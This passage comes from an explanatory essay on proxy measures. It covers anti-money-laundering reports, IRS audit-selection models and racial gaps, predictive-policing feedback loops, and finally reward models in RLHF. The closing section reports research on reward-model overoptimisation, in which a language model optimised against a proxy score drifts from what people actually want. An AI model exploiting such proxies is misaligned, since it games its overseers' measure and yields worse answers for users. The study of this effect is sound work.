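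The Law Commission's *Anti-money laundering* (2019) explains that a person who fails to make a required report commits a crime and can be personally liable. In Takáts's terms, this amounts to a very large fine. The officer bears it herself, while her employer pays for the filing, so she has a strong reason to report anything doubtful.

Willkie and Mayer Brown also mention a broad definition of criminal property and confusion about what the law requires. Clearer guidance would help people who misunderstand the law more than those who understand it but are afraid. The Commission's recommendations aimed to raise the quality of reports and reduce the number of low-value ones. *Kicking the Can Down the Road*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, praised the Commission's analysis but found no bold plan for reform.

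### Managers who lose sight of the purpose

The bankers in Takáts's model know that their extra reports are useless, so they are not showing surrogation, the tendency to mistake a measure for its purpose. In two experiments, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012, *Lost in translation*) found that managers treated measures as substitutes for the strategy behind them, but did so less when their pay depended on several measures of that strategy. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), they found that managers were also less prone to surrogation if they had helped to select the strategy.

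A compliance office might aim to help the police find launderers and measure its work by the number of reports it files. Surrogation, or treating the measure as if it were the goal, seems likely there because the office seldom learns what became of its reports, so nothing corrects a manager who assumes that more is better. But the people who write the reports often seem to know the difference. Jensen and colleagues heard compliance officers at several banks talk about "cover-my-ass reports", and someone who uses that phrase has not confused filing reports with fighting crime. Surrogation is more plausible among executives and outside evaluators, who may see only the totals.

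Lower fines would reduce defensive reporting, but would do little to change the mind of an executive who regards a record number of reports as a success. Additional measures might help if they measured usefulness. Reports filed, alerts closed and average handling time all measure how busy the office is, so the bank might do better to add police ratings of a random sample of its reports. Managers cannot choose the aims of the law, but the bank could involve them in deciding what makes a report useful.

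Government Executive's *When Performance Goals Backfire* (2019), an article for public managers, more bluntly advises loosening the link between metrics and pay. It cites experiments by David Welsh and colleagues in which 61% of people with an outcome goal inflated their results, compared with 44% of those with a learning goal. These results are evidence about cheating more than about surrogation, and 44% is still a high rate. Laboratory participants also don't face prosecution for a missed report, so fear probably explains more of what happens in a bank than any of these experiments suggest.

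### The case for filing a lot

Supporters of heavy reporting can fairly object that laundering convictions are too narrow a test. Van den Beukel and colleagues quote estimates that the United States spends $4.8 billion to $8 billion a year fighting money laundering and obtains fewer than 700 convictions. That is at least about $7 million per conviction, which would be very hard to defend if convictions were the only benefit.

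A report may also be useful years later. The UK authorities store reports for six years, and police forces can consult them during that time. Suppose a bank reports a courier firm and nobody acts on the report. Two years later, detectives investigating a drug gang search for the firm's name and find the account they need. The report has helped to solve a crime, but the statistics on laundering convictions may never reflect it. Jensen and colleagues cite research by Nazzari and Aziani, who found that reports in Italy contribute relevant information to ongoing criminal proceedings, and that many of the proceedings the reports prompt concern offences other than laundering.

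Takáts's argument is much weaker against this use of reports. Dilution harms a government that relies on reports to choose whom to investigate, but a detective who already has a name loses little if the database contains another million reports about other people. Weak reports are therefore easier to defend as an archive than as a list of suspects or as training data for a model.

Reporting may also deter criminals from using banks. Takáts points out that US rules deliberately leave "suspicious" vague so that launderers cannot stay within a known limit, as they do when they split cash deposits to keep each one below $10,000. A criminal who gives up on banks leaves neither a report nor a conviction, so Jensen and colleagues' comparison cannot detect deterrence, as they acknowledge. For the same reason, a high number of reports is not evidence that deterrence is working.

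These benefits have to be weighed against the harm to innocent customers. Banks close the accounts of some people they consider risky, a practice known as debanking. Takáts mentions a highly publicised case in which Bob Dole, the former US Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, was falsely reported for money laundering.

Europol has suggested judging reports by their conversion rate, the share that lead to active investigations. Unlike a simple count, this rate falls when banks file needless reports. But it doesn't count a report that helps an existing investigation as a success, and the police could raise it by opening more investigations. The authorities could instead record each time an investigator opens a stored report, and whether it changed what the investigator did next. If reports filed on weak suspicion hardly ever made a difference, their possible use in later investigations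 would be a poor reason to keep collecting them.

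## US tax audits: which error the model is told to find

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited about 0.5% of individual US tax returns for 2014. An auditor can often establish that a return was wrong and by how much, so a model that selects returns for audit can be trained on much better labels than suspicion reports. But a return can be wrong in many ways, and the IRS has to decide which errors the model should detect.

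### Three returns and three rankings

The IRS keeps the details of its audit selection methods secret so that taxpayers can't manipulate them. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) reports that the IRS has used models since the 1970s to predict who has misreported their tax. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that some audit programmes rank returns by errors of every kind, while others look for only one kind.

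Many of the narrower audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports working people with low or moderate incomes. The credit is *refundable*, so if it exceeds the tax a family owes, the IRS pays the difference. For 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 to a family with three or more children. To claim for a child, a taxpayer must be a parent or other close relative and live with the child for more than half the year. A programme called the Dependent Database used rules and risk scores, with no human review, to select about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited for 2014. According to government documents, the programme's goal is to find people who do not qualify for refundable credits.

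The IRS could reasonably want a model to find returns with some error, returns with an error in a refundable credit, or returns with the most unpaid tax. To see how these aims differ, take three invented taxpayers. A waitress has probably left out some tips. A man claims the EITC for a niece who may have spent most of the year with her mother. A self-employed builder also claims the EITC, but may have left out so much income that he only looks poor enough to qualify. (Unpaid tax here includes credits that the IRS should not have paid.)

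| | Chance of an error | Unpaid tax if there is one | Overclaimed credit if there is one | Expected unpaid tax | Expected overclaimed credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waitress | 90% | $400 | $0 | $360 | $0 |
| Uncle | 60% | $5,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Builder | 30% | $20,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 | $900 |

If the IRS can audit only one of them, it should choose the waitress if it wants to find an error, the uncle if it wants to find an overclaimed credit, and the builder if it wants to recover the most tax. Ranking the three by chance of error gives the reverse of ranking them by expected unpaid tax, even if every number in the table is accurate. In machine learning, predicting whether there is an error is called *classification*, and predicting the amount of unpaid tax is called *regression*.

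### Audits chosen at random

To compare these aims on real returns, researchers need outcomes for returns the IRS did not suspect. Ordinary audits can't provide these because of selective labels. The IRS's National Research Program avoids the problem by auditing a random sample of taxpayers. It samples some groups more heavily than others, and researchers correct for this with weights. Examiners check nearly every line of each return. Between 2010 and 2014 the programme audited roughly 13,500 to 15,500 returns a year, and accounted for about 2% of the audits for 2014.

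Research audits are expensive. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that an ordinary audit of an EITC return without a substantial business costs $23.09 in examiners' time, while a research audit of a similar return costs $263.51. For EITC returns with a substantial business, the figures are $369.70 and $1,110.90. Research audits also burden taxpayers, because people who have given the IRS no reason for suspicion must justify their returns almost line by line.

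Random selection does not help if the examiner fails to find the error. A wealthy taxpayer might keep money in a foreign account that no bank has reported to the IRS, and even a careful examiner could miss it. Black and colleagues cite research by Guyton and colleagues, which found that the programme understates evasion by people with high incomes. The data then record some evaders as honest, and a model trained on the data will learn that similar taxpayers are low risk. This matters less for EITC claimants, because the known inaccuracies are concentrated among people with the highest incomes.

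### The chance of an error or its size

Black and colleagues used nearly 72,000 research audits to test what happens when a model predicts the size of a taxpayer's error instead of the probability of one. They trained several models on three-quarters of the data and applied them to the rest. Each model selected the 0.644% of taxpayers with the highest predictions, which matched the average audit rate from 2010 to 2014 and equals about 1.1 million people nationwide. The researchers counted an error only if it exceeded $200.

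| Model | What it predicts | Unpaid tax found per year | Audits that find no error | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Chance of an error | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest | Chance of an error | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest | Amount of the error | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |
| Perfect knowledge | Amount of the error | $29.40 billion | 0% | $0.33 billion |

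Linear discriminant analysis, which approximates what the IRS has historically used, scores a return by a weighted sum of its features. A random forest is more flexible and averages the predictions of many decision trees. When both predicted the chance of an error, the random forest was much better at avoiding correct returns, but it found only half as much unpaid tax as linear discriminant analysis and selected nobody from the top fifth of earners. When the random forest predicted the amount of unpaid tax instead, it found more than three times as much as before and moved audits towards people with high incomes. Gradient boosting, another flexible method, gave similar results.

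The dollar figures are somewhat uncertain because the test data contained only about 18,000 returns. If each return had the same weight, the top 0.644% would be a little over 100 returns. Still, the differences between predicting the chance of an error and predicting its amount are large and appear with both flexible methods.

This is an example of a proxy that fails when someone selects only its extreme values. Across the whole population, the share of taxpayers with an error rises with income, and the average error is largest among the highest earners, so the chance of an error and its size are somewhat correlated. But hardly any of the taxpayers to whom the random forest assigned the highest probability of an error were among those who owed the most. Black and colleagues suggest that errors on lower-income returns may be easier to predict. For example, a model can be almost certain that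 a waitress left out some tips but much less certain about errors in a rich man's complicated return.

They also tried to correct the distribution of audits by adding fairness rules to the random forest that predicted the chance of an error. One rule required the model to catch the same share of people with errors at every income level. With this rule, the unpaid tax it found fell from $3.05 billion to $0.69 billion, and it still audited too few of the highest earners. A simpler rule, that audit rates must never fall as income rises, cost only about $50 million. Neither rule worked nearly as well as training the model to predict the amount of unpaid tax.

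### Errors in credits or all unpaid tax

Elzayn and colleagues studied a narrower choice, whether audits of EITC claimants should look for overclaimed credits or for unpaid tax of any kind. They began with a question about race. The IRS doesn't ask taxpayers their race, so the researchers estimated it from each person's first name, surname and neighbourhood, using Bayes' rule:

Pr(Black | name, surname, area) ∝ Pr(name | Black) × Pr(surname | Black) × Pr(area | Black) × Pr(Black).

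Suppose a man's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, his surname three times as common and his neighbourhood twice as common. About 12.2% of the population is Black, so the odds that he is Black start at about 0.14 to 1. Multiplying by 2, 3 and 2 raises them to about 1.67 to 1, a probability of 63%. The method assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably false. However, when the researchers matched about 2.5 million tax records to North Carolina's voter register, the estimates tracked people's self-reported race.

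The researchers then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first was a weighted count, which treated the man above as 63% of a Black taxpayer and 37% of a non-Black one. The second fitted a straight line to how audit rates rise with the estimated probability that a taxpayer is Black. The North Carolina data indicated that the weighted count understates the gap and the line overstates it, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

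Among 148 million returns for 2014, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate for everyone else, a difference of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. This is partly because Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, and the IRS audits claimants at a higher rate. But even among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as other claimants. In the main breakdown, this difference among claimants accounts for 70% to 73% of the total gap, and different rates of claiming account for another 20% to 21%. In other breakdowns, the difference among claimants accounts for 32% to 83% of the gap.

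The selection process was almost entirely automated and did not use race. Black claimants tended to have more unpaid tax than other claimants, but the IRS audited them more often even when the amounts were similar. To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used the research audits to simulate selection with different aims, keeping the share of EITC claimants audited at 1.45%. By the weighted count, the actual audit rates were 2.99% for Black claimants and 1.04% for the others.

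| Returns selected by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average unpaid tax per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Actual total unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

A model built to detect overclaimed credits nearly reproduced the real gap. When the researchers changed its target to all unpaid tax, the gap reversed and the average audit found 71% more unpaid tax. An algorithm in American health care went wrong in the same way when it predicted patients' costs instead of their health.

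Different groups of claimants tend to make different errors. Auditors rejected a claimed child on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants'. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that this is partly because fewer Black parents are married, and the rules stop a man from claiming his unmarried partner's child even if he helps support the child. People who hide very large business incomes, like the builder, are disproportionately not Black. A rejected child can cost a taxpayer only as much as the credits are worth, but the tax due on hidden income has no such limit.

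Audits found errors in 89% of the returns selected for predicted overclaimed credits and 90% of those selected for predicted unpaid tax, even though the second group owed about $4,200 more per return. The IRS would not have discovered this difference by counting how often audits found an error.

The choice of aim explains only part of the gap. If the IRS had known exactly who had overclaimed credits, the gap would still have been about 1.1 percentage points, instead of 1.95. Prediction errors seem to account for some of the rest. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a claimant is the child's parent, and the records for children whom Black taxpayers claim are much more likely to omit the father. A real father's claim may therefore look doubtful because the birth record is incomplete.

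A model that predicts total unpaid tax also seems to make uneven errors, but in the other direction. Using it to select audits would result in non-Black claimants being audited at 3.8 times the rate of Black claimants. With perfect knowledge of unpaid tax, the ratio would be 2.2.

### The case for cheap audits

The IRS has good reason to look for overclaimed credits because it can check them cheaply by post. In a *correspondence audit*, it sends a letter asking for proof of, for example, where a child lived, and usually disallows the claim if it gets no reply. At the ordinary audit costs above, a letter to the uncle would recover about $130 for each dollar spent, and an audit of the builder about $16.

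Black and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave each model's audits a budget of $125 million, their estimate of the yearly cost of IRS audits. Auditing down each model's list until the money ran out found $2.2 billion with the random forest that predicted amounts and $3.7 billion with the one that predicted chances. If the IRS instead chose the audits with the best return for their cost, the totals rose to $21.1 billion and $19.0 billion, and nearly all of the audits fell on people with lower incomes.

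Cheap audits have other advantages. By official estimates, about a quarter of EITC spending goes to people who should not have received it, and the IRS can often hold a refund until it has checked the claim, which is easier than getting the money back. A model that predicts the chance of a significant error also leads to fewer unnecessary audits. In the simulation with a fixed number of audits, it selected about 39,000 people who had no significant error. The model that predicted amounts found $7.2 billion more, but selected about 262,000 such people.

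But the $21.1 billion figure is probably far too high. It combines the cost of ordinary audits with the errors that examiners found in research audits, so it would be right only if a cheap letter about one child uncovered everything that a line-by-line check did. If we use the cost of research audits instead, letters would still be cheaper, but auditing an EITC return with a substantial business would be about 4 times as expensive as auditing one without, rather than 16 times.

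Correspondence audits can also look more successful than they are, because the IRS treats a failure to respond as an admission of error. Black and colleagues cite a study in which up to 75% of EITC correspondence audits ended with a finding against the taxpayer because the letter was undeliverable or the taxpayer's reply was missing or insufficient. As with the Child Benefit claimants who never answered HMRC, some of these people may have been entitled to the money. Elzayn and colleagues add that non-response is more common among Black taxpayers.

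Looking for all unpaid tax seems well worth the money if the number of EITC audits stays the same. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the share of audited returns with a substantial business would rise from 3% to 93%. At the usual cost of auditing these returns, the average audit would cost about $345 instead of $33, but it would find about $4,200 more. The IRS would need more money and more skilled examiners, or it would have to do far fewer audits. Fewer audits might encourage more people to overclaim credits, but neither study measures this effect.

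### Fewer credit audits, then fewer auditors

In September 2023, IRS Commissioner Danny Werfel told Congress in his *Commissioner Werfel letter on audit disparity issues* that the agency's own work had confirmed the general findings about the racial gap. The IRS cut the number of correspondence audits focused on refundable credits and, from 2024, used a new scoring model to select EITC returns.

Auditing fewer EITC claimants reduces the overall gap but does not by itself change which of them the IRS selects. If the IRS halved the audit rate for every group of claimants, the gap in percentage points would halve, but Black claimants would still be about three times as likely as others to face an audit.

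*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes two further experiments. One is a machine-learning model intended as an alternative to the Dependent Database for finding people who do not qualify for credits. It might make fewer mistakes about fathers, but it would still be designed to find credit errors. The other, which began in August 2024, selects people who claim the EITC or other credits and report doubtful business expenses, and audits them by post. This is closer to what Elzayn and colleagues recommend, and could make it much cheaper to audit people like the builder. TIGTA criticised the IRS for having no measurable goals for reducing the racial gap, and the IRS agreed to monitor the results every year.

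The Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) says that outside political pressure to crack down on overpayments also influenced what IRS staff set the audit algorithms to look for. The subcommittee considered the new scoring system promising but could not assess it thoroughly.

Since then the IRS has lost many of the people who could carry out difficult audits. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that the agency had 17,517 audit and collection staff in January 2026, almost 10,000 fewer than in fiscal 2024. Revenue from audits fell from $10 billion in fiscal 2024 to $6.5 billion in fiscal 2025. The IRS also opened 26% fewer audits of people with incomes above $400,000. Some of the lost revenue may still arrive, because audits can take years. Hindustan Times' *America’s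 New Tax Mantra* reports that total enforcement revenue rose 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026. But audits of people with incomes of at least $10 million were on course to fall another 39% in 2026, after a 9% drop the year before.

The IRS's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, has told lawmakers that technology is helping the agency target audits more efficiently, according to KBIA's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). Better models might well help a smaller staff, but "efficiently" could mean finding errors in a larger share of audited returns, recovering more tax per audit or recovering more per dollar spent. With fewer skilled examiners, the IRS will be tempted to target errors it can check by post. The administration has proposed further cuts for 2027, although it acknowledges in its own budget document that cutting enforcement loses revenue.

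## Predictive policing: recorded incidents that patrols themselves produce

Predictive policing software uses past records to predict where crime is likely or who is likely to commit it. Most of the research concerns software that ranks places so that officers can patrol the ones at the top. The target is crime, and the proxy is the incidents in the police database. Some incidents are recorded because a victim called the police, and others because an officer saw them on patrol. If a force trains its software on incidents that officers saw, where it patrolled in the past partly determines where it patrols next.

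### Records of where officers looked

Suppose two streets have the same number of drug deals, and an officer on either street sees a deal on one visit in three. Officers visit the first street 27 times in a month and the second street three times. The database will show about nine deals on the first street and one on the second. A model trained on these records will rank the first street far higher, and it will do well in a test against next month's records if the patrols stay the same.

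This is the problem of selective labels again, and it is worse here than at the IRS because the IRS knows which returns it has audited. A list of incidents leaves out patrols on which officers saw nothing, so a street with no records may be quiet, or officers may not have patrolled it.

The best-known program, PredPol (renamed Geolitica in 2021), borrows a model of earthquake aftershocks. It predicts the rate of incidents in a small area at time t as

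rate(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the area's background rate and each tᵢ is the time of an earlier recorded incident there. Every incident makes the predicted rate jump by θω, and the effect then fades at a speed set by ω. In total, each incident adds θ expected incidents. If θ is 0.3, ten recorded incidents lead the model to expect three more than it otherwise would. The formula contains nothing about who recorded an incident or how hard they were looking. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats an explanation of why this suits earthquakes better than crime: seismographs are everywhere, so they record an earthquake wherever it happens.

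### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models one officer who patrols two districts, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each recorded incident, red for A and black for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the district of that colour. If she finds an incident there, she adds another ball of the same colour. The model assumes that she finds crime in each district at its true rate, without prejudice.

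Suppose the true rates are equal, but for some historical reason the record contains 60 incidents from A and 40 from B. Each round, the force sends out 100 patrols, and half of them find an incident. In the first round, 60 patrols go to A and find 30 incidents, and 40 go to B and find 20. The record is now 90 to 60. After a second round it is 120 to 80, and after a third it is 150 to 100. The 150 new incidents have left the original ratio between A and B unchanged.

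When patrols are sent one at a time, chance also affects how they are divided. Ensign and colleagues show that when the true rates are equal, the share of patrols going to A settles at a random value, which follows a beta distribution set by the starting record. If the record starts with one incident from each district, every final share is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one of two identical districts ends up with more than 90% of the patrols.

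If the rates differ at all, the long-run result is more extreme. Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols should be proportional to crime, so with a true rate of 10% in A and 11% in B, B should get 52.4% of the patrols, but its share tends to 100%. B's slightly higher rate produces a few more records, which lead to more patrols there, which produce more records.

This result is about an infinitely long run, and it is worth working out how long that is. Starting with 100 records from each district, the average path goes like this:

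| Records from A | Records from B | Patrols sent to B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,259 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 15,849 | 61% |
| 349 billion | 3.1 trillion | 90% |

No police force will reach the last row. The process is much faster if the software discards old incidents, as PredPol does, because the record stays small and each new discovery carries more weight. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share moved towards 100%.

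### Discounting the discoveries

The number of visits causes the trouble. In the urn, the expected share of new records that come from A is

λ_A n_A / (λ_A n_A + λ_B n_B),

where λ is a district's true rate and n is its number of existing records. The n's should not be there. To remove them, Ensign and colleagues propose that the software ignore each discovery with a probability equal to the share of patrols its district receives. If 90% of patrols go to A, the software throws away 90% of what officers find in A and 10% of what they find in B.

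In the example with equal rates, officers find 30 incidents in A and the software keeps 40% of them, or 12. It keeps 60% of the 20 incidents from B, which is also 12. The record becomes 72 to 52, and A's share falls from 60% to 58%, then to 57% and 56% in the next two rounds, and eventually to 50%. With rates of 10% and 11%, the share going to B would settle at the correct 52.4%. Survey statisticians make a very similar correction when they give less weight to people they were more likely to interview. A police force can apply the correction without changing the software, since it only has to filter the incidents that go in.

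The correction accounts for how often officers visit but not what they do when they arrive. If officers in A search everybody they meet and officers in B mostly stay in the car, the record will still be wrong. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy may fail when discoveries no longer reflect the true rate. Sending the officer to a district chosen by coin toss would also reveal the true rates, much as random audits do for the IRS, but it has the same weakness.

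Residents' reports help a good deal because they come in from both districts, wherever the officer is. If residents report crime at its true rate and the software gives reports and discoveries equal weight, the formula in the paper implies that B would get 53.6% of the patrols in the long run, instead of 52.4%. Ensign and colleagues rightly stress that reports do not remove the error completely, but an error of about one percentage point is far from a runaway loop. In their simulations, however, PredPol itself still seemed prone to runaway feedback with a large number of reports.

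### Drug records in Oakland

The urn model's results depend on its assumptions. Testing whether real police records are lopsided requires another measure of the same crime. For drug use, Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) estimates how many users lived in each part of Oakland by combining a 2011 national health survey with an artificial population that matched the city's demographics.

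Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents with patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey suggested that both groups used drugs at roughly the same rate. Lum and Isaac concluded that such software is "predicting future policing, not future crime".

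In a further simulation, they assumed that targeted patrols would increase the incidents observed in an area by 20%, and fed the extra incidents back into the algorithm. Its crime predictions became more and more concentrated in the areas it had already chosen.

One objection is that people do not always take drugs at home. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum replies that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession. A survey of users is weaker evidence of where people sell drugs, and dealing may well be more concentrated. Still, the gap is 200 to 1, so the estimates could be far off and a large gap would remain.

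As Lum points out, the simulated loop does not depend on the survey. It does depend on the 20%, which the researchers chose rather than measured. The Markup (2021), an American news outlet that investigates technology, also notes that the study used no actual PredPol predictions. The study is therefore good evidence that drug records are a poor proxy for drug use, but much weaker evidence about how fast a real police force would make those records worse.

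### The developers' reply

PredPol answered that it did not predict drug crimes. According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company said this was because police can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods. That is a fair defence of the product, and in making it the company also accepted Lum and Isaac's main point about drug records.

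Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) extend this reply in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Brantingham and Mohler helped to found PredPol. The three argue that most predictive policing tools use data on crimes like burglary and robbery, which victims usually report, so any feedback loop would send officers back to places where residents are asking for help.

For burglary, the loop might run the other way. A patrol is unlikely to discover a burglary that the householder would never have noticed, but it may deter one. Reports from the most heavily patrolled places would then fall, and the software would gradually send officers elsewhere.

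But victims do not report every crime. A government survey in 2019 found that only 41% of victims of violent crime in the United States had told the police. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Akpinar and colleagues, who simulated crime in Bogotá and removed some of it to match how often victims in each district report. Two models predicted too few hotspots in districts where people report less. The simulations included no patrols, so a feedback loop from patrols could not have caused this. Using reports instead of arrests can therefore keep a proxy from getting worse but still leave it as poor as it was at the start.

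### Arrests in Los Angeles

Brantingham and colleagues also had data from real officers. Between November 2011 and January 2013, police in three divisions of Los Angeles received a daily map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, where they were to spend any spare time. A random draw decided whether the algorithm or a police analyst made the day's map, and the officers did not know which had made it. The maps covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

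Black, Latino and white people made up about the same proportions of those arrested on algorithm days and analyst days, and the total number of arrests in each division hardly changed. Inside the boxes, however, officers made 326 arrests on algorithm days and 169 on analyst days, adjusted for the unequal numbers of days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this difference to the algorithm's more accurate predictions, because its boxes also contained about twice as many reported crimes. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

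The comparison between the algorithm and the analyst is well designed, but as Brantingham and colleagues say, it cannot show whether arrests were biased on both kinds of day. It also leaves out stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The numbers inside the boxes are small, too. In the Southwest division, black people made up 70% of those arrested in the analyst's boxes and 76% of those arrested in the algorithm's, a difference that could easily be due to chance but could also be real.

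The trial was also badly suited to finding a feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random within the same divisions, so whatever officers found on an algorithm day presumably entered the records that both the algorithm and the analyst used the next morning. A loop that built up over months would have affected both sets of predictions.

The Oakland and Los Angeles results are compatible, because software can be no worse than the analyst it replaces while both depend on a distorted record. Semsar and colleagues compared predictive software with ordinary hotspot policing, which sends officers to places with a lot of recorded crime, in a 300-day simulation of Baltimore. Both methods produced feedback between patrols and recorded crime. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate at first, but its bias grew faster. In some versions of the simulation, the extra patrols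 went to white neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias depends on the city's records.

### Predictions that nobody followed

A crime forecast is hard to check once police have acted on it. If officers visit a box and nothing happens, the forecast may have been wrong or their presence may have deterred a crime. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that a deployed prediction is an intervention, and that its accuracy on old data is weak evidence that it helps.

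The police department in Plainfield, New Jersey, paid for Geolitica in 2018 but hardly ever used it to direct patrols, so the software's predictions could be tested against crime reports that those patrols had little influence on. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) checked whether each of the 23,631 predictions that no patrol had visited matched a later crime report by type, place and time. Fewer than 100 did, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023).

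| | Predictions | Predictions that matched | Reported crimes anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 20 of 139 |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 8 of 116 |

The Markup's conclusion that the software did only slightly better than somebody throwing darts at a map seems too harsh for robbery and assault. Any given location will very rarely have a robbery on any given shift, so even a good forecast will usually be wrong. The software used about 360 locations, and each shift lasted about half a day. Even if all 139 robberies and assaults had happened in those locations, a location and shift picked at random would have matched one only about 0.07% of the time, ignoring overlaps between locations. The software's rate was 0.6%, which is several times better. For burglary, the random rate would be about 0.05% and the software's was 0.1%, so the software added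 very little.

Doing better than random selection is also a low standard, because crime clusters in a few places and officers know many of them. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which stopped using the software, wrote that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience. A fairer test would compare the software with a list of the blocks that had the most crime last year.

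The Markup had earlier compared predictions with arrests in 11 police departments. Arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. If patrols had followed the predictions closely and produced many arrests, the rates should have differed. Perhaps extra patrols lead to few extra arrests, or officers in other cities ignored the software too.

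### The tools in 2025 and 2026

Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023, and the policing technology company SoundThinking hired its engineers and moved its customers to a similar product. Amnesty International UK reported in February 2025 that at least 33 British police forces had used predictive tools, 32 of them to predict where crime would happen. Amnesty is campaigning for a ban on such tools, and its count includes forces that may have stopped using them.

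R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a think-tank review from July 2026, calls the results of place-based prediction mixed but describes careful use as promising. 24 Канал's *Камеры, алгоритмы и полиция* reports that police in Sarasota, Florida, began a pilot with university researchers in February 2026 to forecast crime and help decide where to send patrols. The British government is setting up a national centre for AI in policing, and RUSI's *Police.AI* lists predictive analytics among the tools such a centre could introduce.

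The term "predictive policing" now also covers tools that select people. In September 2026, Techdirt cited a 404 Media report that US Border Patrol units were analysing Americans' financial records and passing tips to local police, who then pulled drivers over. Selective labels are a problem here too, because the police learn only what was in the cars they stopped.

### Where the loop closes

A feedback loop forms when the software adds the crimes that officers discover to its record at full weight, as if an officer had been equally likely to be anywhere. Sending officers to places with a lot of recorded crime and having them write down what they find does not create the loop by itself. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation by Chapman and colleagues that isolates the effect of the feedback. Crime was spread evenly and at random, and police went to the ten areas that PredPol ranked highest.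 Clear hotspots appeared within 48 days. When the researchers removed the feedback without changing the algorithm, no hotspots formed.

The same step makes the forecast look accurate, because the records a force uses to check its forecasts include incidents that officers found by following those forecasts. In the example of the two equal districts, the forecast based on the record was for 60% of new recorded incidents to come from A, and exactly 60% did in every round.

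## AI systems: flags and unusual activity as signs of misbehaviour

AI developers use proxies to score the quality of a system's output during training and to detect misbehaviour once the system is running. Goodhart's law is easier to study in training, because researchers can choose how strongly to optimise the proxy and then measure the effect on the target.

### A reward model and the judge behind it

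Most people can say which of two answers they prefer, though hardly anyone could write down a formula for a good answer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a developer collects many such comparisons and uses them to train a *reward model*, a program that predicts, as a single number, how much people would like a given answer to a question. The developer then adjusts a language model so that its answers get higher numbers. The target is an answer that people would judge good, and the proxy is the reward model's number.

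Researchers would need people to judge an enormous number of answers to find where a reward model's scores diverge from human judgement. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided that expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained much smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

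They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. This is pure selection, like raising a threshold on a fixed pool of cases. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both, the researchers measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model, using the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

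KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R closely followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets how much the early optimisation helps, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Suppose, using invented values, that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score is measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average.

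| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
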